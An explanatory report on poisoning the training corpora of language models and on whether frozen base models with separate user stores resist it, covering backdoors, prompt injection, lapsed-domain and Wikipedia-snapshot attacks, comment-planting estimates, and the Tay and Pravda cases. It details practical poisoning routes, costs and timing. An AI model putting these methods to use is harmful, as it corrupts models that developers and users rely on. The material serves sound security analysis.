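# Data poisoning of training corpora, and whether frozen base models with separately stored user data resist it

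## What data poisoning is and what a frozen model with a separate store is

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. The attacker does not need to break into anything, because the developer collects the planted examples along with everything else and trains on them as usual. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes poisoning as a manipulation after which "standard learning procedures inadvertently optimize an adversarial objective".

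Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, are exposed to data poisoning because their developers take most of the training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. A possible protection is to stop training on a fixed date, leave the model unchanged, and keep whatever users supply afterwards in a separate store that the model reads from when it answers.

### From corpus to assistant

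A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the surrounding program randomly picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Apart from this randomness, an answer depends on the weights and the input text, and the distinction between them matters for much of this subject.

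Training sets the weights. It starts from a corpus, the collection of text or other data on which the model trains. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program goes through the corpus, checks how probable the model made each token that actually came next, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that raises that probability. For a token $x_t$ with the preceding text $x_{<t}$, the simplest form of the step is

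$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $\eta$ for a small step size. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote the passage or why. A planted page moves the weights by the same rule as an encyclopedia article.

Training corpora are too large for any staff to read. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, which meant 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. Commercial models can be far bigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) write that undoing the damage from poisoning may require retraining the model from scratch.

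A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training further adjusts the weights learned in pretraining to turn the model into something people can use. Developers show it example answers to imitate, train it towards answers that human raters preferred, and increasingly set it tasks whose results a program can check. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, that pretraining uses a great deal of low-quality web text, while post-training uses a small amount of high-quality text.

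In the NIST document, "base model" means the product of pretraining alone. For an operator who runs one model for many customers, it means the shared model that serves all of them, after any post-training. This second sense is the one that matters for proposals to freeze the base model.

### What attackers want

Write $D$ for the clean corpus, $P$ for the planted examples and $T$ for the training procedure, which turns data into weights. The attacker looks for a small $P$ that makes

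$$G\big(T(D \cup P)\big)$$

as large as possible, where $G$ measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker's purpose. The kinds of poisoning differ mainly in $G$, and an imaginary seaside town called Velmora can supply a harmless example of each.

The crudest aim of data poisoning is to make a model worse in general. If a prankster fills the web with pages of scrambled sentences about Velmora and other places, a model trained on them writes worse on every subject. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and point out that it usually shows up in ordinary performance measures, which limits its use to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

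Targeted poisoning is meant to make a model give a wrong answer on a chosen subject. For example, if a few dozen pages planted in the training corpus state that the Velmora clock tower has five faces instead of four, the model repeats the error but stays accurate about other towers.

Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim or a product without needing a special input to trigger the preference. Suppose a kettle maker plants conversations in the training data that compare its kettle with a rival's and always favour its own. Anyone who later asks the model for advice on kettles may get a biased answer. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) built 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons of this sort, and the planted answer in the factual ones was always false. These cases could also count as targeted poisoning, which uses the same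 mechanism but differs in how widely the effect spreads across questions.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be some text or a pattern. A model with a harmless backdoor might answer in rhyme whenever a message mentions a particular Velmora street, and in prose otherwise. Testers who do not know the street will probably never see the rhymes, so the usual evaluations can miss a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues note. The trigger may be an odd string that the attacker has to put into the model's input later. It may also be ordinary text that users supply in their own work, in which case the attacker does not need to do anything after training.

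These categories overlap, and researchers divide them in different ways. Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, three of which were backdoors. One of those three made the model produce gibberish, so it combined general damage with a trigger. Graf and colleagues instead classify attackers by their target. Some target a model's users by steering what it tells them, and others want to damage the model itself.

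In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one such attack from pretraining to finished agent. They pretrained models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text with planted documents mixed in, then post-trained them, on clean data only, into agents that run commands on a computer. The attacker could add documents making up to 0.1% of the corpus's tokens, but knew nothing about the model, the training recipe or the software around the finished agent. The planted behaviour was still present in the finished agent. Because 0.1% of this corpus is 100 million tokens, the experiment is stronger evidence that the attack is possible than that it requires few resources.

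Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. The rules for counting a success vary a good deal, so a rate means little without its rule. In their main results, Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if the agent misbehaved in at least one run. For belief manipulation, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to two prepared replies and did not look at written answers.

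Data poisoning is older than language models. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms from suspicious network traffic. Others filled spam with words common in ordinary letters, which made spam filters reject legitimate mail. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a widely used kind of classifier that separates two classes of examples by a boundary. They trained it on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, and searched step by step for the one added image that would harm it most. In the runs they display, that image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. These numbers do not carry over to language models, because the attacker knew the algorithm and the training set, and an outsider is likely to control far less than one percent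 of a web corpus. In 2017, Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors with BadNets. They put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them, and the trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had picked.

### Poisoning and prompt injection

Prompt injection is a different attack that is often discussed alongside data poisoning. The attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while it is answering, and the model follows them. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two by what the attacker controls. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data, while indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the instructions, requires control over a resource that the model takes in while it runs, such as a document or web page. Injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one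 run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

The practical difference is how long the effect lasts and how an operator ends it. Suppose the Velmora museum's web page contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to praise the museum café. An assistant that opens the page may praise the café, but others are unaffected, and the effect ends once the museum deletes the line. If the museum had instead spread its praise through a training corpus, deleting it after training would be too late, because training would already have changed the model's weights.

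An attacker can also combine the two by planting a backdoor through the corpus and later putting its trigger on a page the agent will read. Hu and colleagues simulated this as one of their two settings.

Tampering with stored text has features of both data poisoning and prompt injection. An attacker might slip a false document into the collection of reference texts that a company's assistant searches before it answers. This resembles data poisoning, since the attacker plants the document in advance and it has no effect until someone asks about its subject. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Chen and colleagues who explored putting a very small number of poisoned entries in such a collection to produce backdoor behaviour "in a training-free manner". But the document acts only by entering the model's input, so Vassilev and colleagues list "knowledge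 base poisoning" among the techniques of indirect prompt injection. A plausible false statement may be enough, even if the document contains no instruction.

A document in the store becomes training data once someone trains a model on it. A planted passage can therefore be data poisoning, prompt injection or both, depending on how the operator uses it. The term "data poisoning" is best kept for training data, and "poisoned store" for planted text that a model only reads.

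### A frozen base with data kept outside it

A model's weights are frozen when no data from users or the web changes them after a fixed date. In the design this report considers, the operator freezes the base model and keeps later data in a separate store that the system reads from when it answers.

The separately stored data can be documents, user memory or adapters. Documents are kept in a searchable collection. In retrieval, software searches this collection for passages relevant to a query and copies them into the model's input. User memory consists of facts and instructions that an assistant saves about one user and reads in later conversations. An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights that the system uses with the frozen base for one user or customer. Documents and memories stay as text, but adapters are produced by training, so a system that uses them still learns from new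 data, in weights separate from the base.

For a user $u$ who sends a message $x$, the system draws its answer $y$ from

$$y \sim p_{\theta,\,a_u}(\,\cdot \mid x, r_u),$$

where $\theta$ is the frozen base, $a_u$ the user's adapter if there is one, and $r_u$ the text that the software has fetched from documents and memory. Part of the appeal is convenience. The NIST glossary notes that retrieval lets an operator change what a system knows without retraining it.

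Suppose a user named Marta tells her assistant that the number 12 bus no longer stops at the hospital. During that conversation, her sentence is part of $x$ and can shape every reply. When the conversation ends, $\theta$ is unchanged, but the software may have saved the sentence to her memory. If it did, then when she asks a month later how to get to an appointment there, the software places the sentence before her question and the answer leaves out the number 12. Another passenger who asks the same question gets the old route, because the software searches his memory, not hers. If Marta works for the bus company and has permission to add to a document store that all passengers share, her sentence can appear in any passenger's input. If the system keeps an adapter for her, a short training run changes $a_{\text{Marta}}$ but not $\theta$.

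If a system instead trains its shared weights on conversations, the operator logs them, selects some for training (perhaps the ones users rated highly), and runs an update like the one above with Marta's words as the passage. This update changes $\theta$, though one sentence seen once may leave no visible trace. If the sentence does take hold, every passenger can get the answer that the bus skips the hospital from the next version of the model, although nothing in their input would account for it and the operator has no database row to delete. If the sentence is also false and a rival bus company has sent it from many accounts, this is data poisoning by conversation, which an attacker can do without publishing a web page.

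Systems that keep learning from use had this weakness well before chatbots. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) noted that classifiers retrained on data collected in operation could be poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case from industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on new sensor readings because the readings drift over the years. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to miss a later attack.

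### Two claims

People who recommend the frozen design tend to say that later data cannot poison it. That sentence can mean either of two things.

- Claim A: data that arrive after the freeze cannot alter the shared weights. At any later time, $\theta$ is what it was on the day of the freeze.
- Claim B: data that arrive after the freeze cannot make the system behave badly. Whatever later users, documents and web pages supply, the answers $y$, and any actions the system takes, stay acceptable.

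Neither claim implies the other. Claim A is only about $\theta$, but $y$ also depends on $x$, $r_u$ and $a_u$. Claim B might hold even when claim A is false, for example if an operator retrained the shared weights every week on carefully checked data, though this would take effort and luck.

Claim B is also the vaguer of the two, since "badly" can cover failures of very different severity. If Marta saves a mistaken line that spoils only her own directions, that is a smaller failure than a stranger's document misdirecting every passenger. A design could resist one but not the other, so any test of claim B has to specify whose data can affect whose answers.

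Both claims apply only to data that arrives after the freeze. Poison that entered the training corpus before then is already part of $\theta$ and stays there for as long as the operator uses the model, so an assessment of a frozen system has to start with who could write to that corpus.

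## Finding out who can write into a web-scale corpus

An assessor can begin with a list of the corpus's sources. For each source, they need to know who can change it, when the corpus builder copies it, and how much of it the builder's software discards before training.

The largest source for most text corpora is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected in roughly monthly crawls. Graf and colleagues put its share of the available documents at 97% for Dolma 3 and 100% for FineWeb, both openly published training corpora. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of hidden instructions on web pages, Common Crawl finds pages through its earlier crawls and through the sitemaps and feeds that sites publish. Site owners do not have to apply to be included. About half of the October 2025 crawl contained 1.2 billion addresses on nearly 25 million hosts.

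*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. Presumably very little of this text is hostile, but it is too common for a developer to treat as a sign of an attack.

The main ways in for an outsider are these:

| Way in | Who can use it | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a website | Anyone | A crawler finds the site and the filters keep its pages |
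| Buying a lapsed domain that a dataset lists | Anyone who can pay the registration fee | Someone downloads the dataset after the purchase |
| Editing Wikipedia | Anyone whom its administrators have not blocked | The edit is still there when the snapshot program reads the article |
| Commenting on other people's pages | Anyone on some sites, account holders on others | The comment stays up until a crawler visits, then survives text extraction and filtering |
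| Uploading code to a public repository | Account holders | The corpus builder collects the repository and keeps the file |
| Buying advertisements | Advertisers | The advertisement's text appears in the page that the crawler saves |

### Lapsed domains

Some datasets are only lists of addresses. LAION-400M, for instance, pairs the web addresses of about 400 million images with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from handing out copies of the images, so everyone who trains on such a dataset has to download them again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an outsider could use the gap between listing and downloading. They called the attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. It has four steps:

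1. The maintainer's program visits an address, finds a photograph of Velmora harbour, and records the address with the caption.
2. The site's owner stops paying for the domain name, and the registration lapses.
3. Somebody else buys the name and can now choose what the address returns.
4. A developer downloads the dataset and receives the new owner's image with the old caption.

The buyer cannot alter captions or add entries to the list. But the buyer controls the domain for as long as it is registered, so they don't need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

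To see how much of the data was on domains that were for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets. They did this from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Expired domains held 0.71% of LAION-400M and 1.51% of COYO-700M, a similar dataset with about 750 million images. The researchers then ranked the domains that registrars offered for sale by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M, for $60 a year.

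New datasets have the same problem. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than 1,000 dollars. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains to lapse.

Buying old domains helps an attacker only if people still download old datasets. To check this, the team bought six domains from each dataset, logged the incoming requests, and answered every image request with an error message. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of that address's requests to their servers were for that dataset. Even by this strict count, they saw more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

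The fixed caption doesn't protect a dataset much either. In their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets, or 0.00025% of the data per target, and left the captions alone. An image classifier trained on the altered copy mislabeled the chosen picture for 60% of the targets.

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader detect any change to a file. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program, but it is still optional, and three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. An assessor therefore has to find out when the developer downloaded the images and whether the software checked their hashes.

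The attack matters less for text from Common Crawl, which distributes stored copies of pages, so someone who buys a lapsed domain has to wait for the next crawl like any other site owner.

### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live pages and publishes complete copies, called snapshots or dumps. Anyone can edit the live articles, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next snapshot. If a snapshot does include a bad edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even after volunteers repair the article.

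Frontrunning poisoning, the other attack that Carlini and colleagues describe, consists of making the edit shortly before the snapshot program reads the article. The difficulty is knowing when that will be. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month, and the job takes nearly a day. Several programs divide the articles between them and read each batch in order of article number, at a pace that changes little from one snapshot to the next. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes the starting time. The predicted reading time of article $i$ is then

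$$\hat t_i = t_0 + \left(\hat t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}\right),$$

where $t_0$ and $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ are the starting times of the current and previous snapshots, and $\hat t_{i,\text{prev}}$ is the estimated time at which the program read the article last time. If the previous snapshot started at midnight and reached the article on Velmora at 9:40, and the next one starts at 1:00, the program should get there at about 10:40.

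Wikipedia does not publish $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, so the researchers reconstructed it from the edits that the previous snapshot included and those it narrowly missed. The reconstruction was off by at most 27 minutes on average. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes of the time they later reconstructed for it. An attacker could therefore expect to predict the snapshot time to within about an hour. In 18 months of edits, roughly 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

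A malicious edit fails if it comes after the snapshot program has read the article, or so early that a volunteer undoes it first. Carlini and colleagues looked for the best time to edit and estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot. They present this as the ability to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but that would require editing every article, and they acknowledge that blocks and rate limits would probably interfere. For a single article, 6.5% is about one chance in fifteen. They write in their introduction that their attacks "guarantee" malicious examples will appear, which is too strong for this attack, even allowing for their cautious assumptions. The attacker can try again at the next snapshot, but a corpus normally contains only one snapshot.

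Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and run more regularly, which makes them more predictable. Of the 35 other languages the team examined, 22 had a higher estimated success rate than English, and the highest was 25.3%.

How much this matters depends on Wikipedia's share of the corpus. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published their paper, but the paper reports no change to the snapshot procedure.

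### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues examined a way into the rest of the web, through pages whose owners let strangers add text. Their imagined attacker posts comments automatically on a great many sites, without knowing which pages a developer will use. They call their method HALFLIFE. It estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training corpus by multiplying the chances of passing each stage:

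$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable}).$$

"Injectable" means that the page accepts outside text, and "captured" means that the planted text remains after software converts the page to plain text. The paper measures all three factors on pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl.

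They found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages. In saved copies of such pages they replaced the existing comments with prepared questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and ran an extraction program that strips out menus and other clutter. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. They then applied Dolma 3's filters one after another. Rules about such things as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through, the filter for English let through 40.4% of those, and a program that scores quality let through 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%. Altogether,

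$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

so about 0.13% of attempts, or one in 750, would put a comment into the corpus.

Most of the filtering losses had little to do with the planted text, since only 7.2% of the pages passed the filters even with their original comments. The researchers also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, but survival did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate each page as a whole, and a comment is a small part of it. This limits what an attacker can gain from better wording, but it also means that the filters were not checking specifically for planted comments.

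An attacker could buy advertisements to put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages. A browser normally fetches an advertisement by running a script after the page has loaded, whereas Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared inside sealed frames that text extraction cannot read. The little advertising text they could extract was leaked code or links generated by Google. Their test covered only advertisements placed automatically by outside networks, not sponsored articles, which publishers approve and put on their pages themselves.

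### What the figure of 190,000 pages is worth

Graf and colleagues turn their percentage into an estimate of the work involved. Souly and colleagues had found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. To get 250 documents into the corpus at 0.13% each, an attacker would have to try

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

pages. That is less than 0.01% of the addresses in a single crawl, if the October 2025 crawl is typical, and automated software could manage it.

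The figure overstates the difficulty of the attack in one respect. It applies to an attacker who picks pages blindly, and 96.6% of pages have no comment system. An attacker who looks for comment boxes first can skip those pages and, by the same estimates, would need about 6,300 successfully posted comments, since $250 / (0.719 \times 0.055) \approx 6{,}300$.

Attempts to post may fail because many comment systems require an account. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, accepted posts without one. The 3.4% must come from a different sample, which had only 181,857 pages in total, so multiplying the two percentages is risky. If the 23% did hold in that sample, an attacker without accounts would need to try over 800,000 pages.

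Moderators and spam filters would remove some of the posted comments. Nobody has measured how many, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites. They tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with settings that allowed anonymous comments. They also took their pages from a crawl that had already happened, so their formula doesn't account for the chance that the crawler returns to a page while the comment is still up.

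The larger problem is that the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study were much longer than the comments. They averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, at the ratio of words to tokens that Graf and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper. Matching the documents' total of 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 comments, and at 0.13% each, an attacker would have to try about 6.5 million pages. Neither 6.5 million nor 190,000 is a measured threshold. When Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch, they varied the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text, but not the length of the documents, so it is unclear whether poisoning a model takes a certain number of documents or a certain amount of poisoned text.

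The two studies also planted different kinds of text. The 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger, while the comments were fluent recommendations of one company over another. The 5.5% survival rate was measured on the fluent comments and may not hold for gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on planted text, the recommendations survived in 65.3% of documents and the random characters in 1.2%.

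The models that Graf and colleagues trained on planted recommendations might be a better comparison. The smallest dose they gave their largest model works out to about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. That dose clearly shifted the pretrained model's preferences, but little of the shift remained after post-training.

The estimate also depends on the choice of filters. Graf and colleagues measured one pipeline, the chain of programs that turns a raw crawl into a corpus. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through reproductions of three others. The pipeline for C4, an older web corpus, kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's kept 8.7%, and DCLM-baseline's, which relies on a trained quality classifier, kept 0.2%. Substituting these rates for the last two factors in the HALFLIFE formula changes the 190,000 pages to about 48,000,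 85,000 and 3.7 million respectively. The substitution is rough, because the sample was not limited to pages with comments and 0.2% of it is only about four pages. Still, the choice of pipeline alone can change the estimate more than seventyfold.

Graf and colleagues provide good evidence that planted comments could get through a real filtering pipeline, but they do not establish how many an attacker would need.

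### A check against a real corpus

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked part of this kind of estimate against text that people had already put on the web. They looked at eight sites that opponents of AI run to feed crawlers machine-generated text, either to spoil training data or to waste the crawlers' time. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of the sites and no generated text from the other five, one of which blocked AI crawlers.

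Not every archived page ends up in a corpus. FineWeb used crawls only up to June 2025, and one of the three sites had pages in them. Two of those crawls held 36 of the site's pages, and the researchers found one of those pages in FineWeb. When they ran the site's archived pages through their own copy of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived. At that rate, about one of the 36 pages would reach FineWeb, which matches what they found, though one page is thin evidence.

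Code may be easier to get into a corpus than prose. One of the sites also serves programs with deliberate mistakes, and human reviewers found defects in 66.5% of a sample. Yet 93.6% of the site's code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a model trained on public code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. The filters check the form of a file, not whether the program works. However, StarCoder2's developers collected code from repositories, so someone would first have to upload the defective files to one.

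All these estimates rely on crawls and filters that anyone can inspect. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out that companies that run their own crawlers do not publish what they fetch or what they keep. An operator who licenses a base model from such a company cannot make a similar estimate without asking the company for its list of sources, the dates on which it copied them, and the share of pages that its filters removed.

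## Judging reported cases of poisoning outside the laboratory

News stories call a chatbot "poisoned" in very different circumstances. Sometimes the chatbot may have learned from bad data. In other cases it found a false web page seconds before it answered, or only repeated what a user had typed. Four questions help to tell such cases apart:

1. Did somebody place the material on purpose, in order to influence a model?
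2. Did the material enter a model's training data?
3. Did the model behave differently as a result?
4. Did the difference come from the weights, or from text that the system found by search when it answered?

A case is successful data poisoning only if someone planted the material, a developer trained a model on it, and the resulting weights produce the bad behaviour.

It is hardest to establish that the planted material caused the behaviour. If $D$ is again the clean corpus, $P$ the planted examples, $T$ the training procedure and $G$ the measure of the attacker's success, the effect of the poison is

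$$\Delta = G\big(T(D \cup P)\big) - G\big(T(D)\big).$$

In a laboratory, researchers can train one model with the suspicious pages and one without them, then compare the two. A company that sells a chatbot has little reason to train the second model, so outsiders can at best observe the one trained with those pages.

The role of search is easier to check. A tester can ask the same question with web search on and off. If a false claim disappears when search is off, it came from the search results. Timing can also show that search was the source. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Developers do not train and release a large model in a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page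 by search, although the post's title refers to training data.

### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft launched a Twitter chatbot called Tay that imitated a teenage girl. Within a day Tay was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline.

Nobody disputes that some users deliberately tried to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay produce offensive messages. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) attributes the messages to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it does not name. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a command that made Tay repeat anything a user said. A message produced that way is not evidence that Tay learned from users, because the offensive words were already in the input.

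The dispute is over whether Tay also learned from its users. According to MITRE, Tay used their messages as training data and then repeated the abuse, unprompted, to innocent people. Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018) gives this view some support. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and the magazine reports that Tay had no safeguards on the type of data it would absorb.

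Smerity argues in *TayAndYou* that Tay's problems originated before its launch. Many of the replies that attracted attention were near-exact copies of older tweets, including one from a month earlier, so Tay could not have learned them from its attackers. Smerity thinks Tay may not have learned anything while it was online.

A 2016 news report in the AI Incident Database notes that Tay gave both a flattering and a hostile answer about the same celebrity without being asked to repeat either. Tay could have learned such lines from users that day, or they could have been in its data from the start. Better evidence that it learned them from users would be a phrase that Tay first received from an attacker and later used in a conversation with someone else, without the repeat command. Microsoft's post contains no such example and does not claim that Tay learned the abuse.

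It is also unclear how Tay would have learned from users, because Microsoft did not publish its design. Its near-exact copies of old tweets could have come from a neural network that had memorised them or from a program that looked up stored replies. If Tay used stored replies, new abuse added to them would have poisoned the store without changing any weights. Tay is therefore a doubtful case of data poisoning, although it is well documented that users made it repeat things.

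### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, cites counts of over 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024.

The operators clearly mean to spread propaganda, but it is less certain that they mean to influence language models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network writes nothing itself and copies from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* says the group found the pages so awkward for human readers that it suspected they were meant for machines, a tactic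 it named "LLM grooming". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, by the people who coined the term, refers only to a "potential intent". The operators may have other reasons to run sites that hardly anyone reads, such as impressing whoever pays for them.

#### What the audits measured

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) says that the articles were in the chatbots' training data. Testing answers cannot show this if the chatbots can search the web, because they could have found the articles there.

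Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In their own test in April 2025, they put each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. They counted an answer as supporting disinformation if it confirmed a known false claim.

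Only 21 answers, or 5%, did so. Another count covered links to Pravda sites, which appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those answers used the links to support a false claim. The links also clustered by type of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Five on very specific claims in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
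| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds little except the propaganda. They argue that if grooming had worked, links to Pravda should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

The evidence that search was responsible is stronger than they suggest. Almost all the links came from Copilot. Microsoft had adopted OpenAI's GPT-4o for Copilot the year before, so if Copilot still used it, two products with much the same model behaved very differently. A difference between their search systems would be the obvious explanation.

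The evidence against grooming is weaker. The 416 answers come from only 52 prompt-chatbot pairs, each tried eight times, and most of the chatbots answered consistently across tries. A propagandist could also target data voids, where a false story has no competition. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates everything in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a fair argument about the operators' intentions, but it has no bearing on whether their pages entered a training corpus.

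Later audits show how much the rate depends on the questions and the counting rule. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because they lacked mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of 128 answers. This rate applies to unfavourable topics, not ordinary use. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found the network cited in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

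Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. An answer can cite a source while rejecting its claim, so these figures don't measure how often the assistants repeated falsehoods. The share of answers citing such sources did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

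#### Evidence from the training data

To find out whether the articles entered training data, a researcher has to search the data itself, which is practical for public crawls. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, used 1,482 hours of processor time to search 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains linked to the network. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found Pravda content in Common Crawl, along with material from the Russian broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an operation it connects to the Chinese government.

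DFRLab also found that a major open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) could sometimes be prompted to reproduce such content nearly verbatim. This matters more than finding the content in Common Crawl, because developers filter out most Common Crawl pages. When such a model runs without search, a long passage that isn't in the prompt can only come from the weights. This is the best evidence so far that propaganda of this kind has passed through a real training pipeline.

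A model that can continue an article from its opening lines has not necessarily been poisoned successfully, because its answers may still contradict the article's claims when a user asks about them. The source of the passage is also hard to identify, because the Pravda sites copy text that is available elsewhere, and a model that can reproduce an RT story may have learned it from RT.

DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is reasonable if it means that the data contain state propaganda. But DFRLab introduces this finding by citing an experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, not political claims. No audit described here shows that Pravda articles changed a production chatbot's answers by altering its weights.

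Developers can exclude the sites in advance. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the model's developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and that they knew of no earlier language model whose makers had filtered Russian state propaganda in this way. If they are right, other developers were relying on filters designed for other purposes to keep Pravda pages out of their models.

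### Poison Fountain and the spoiling of crawled data

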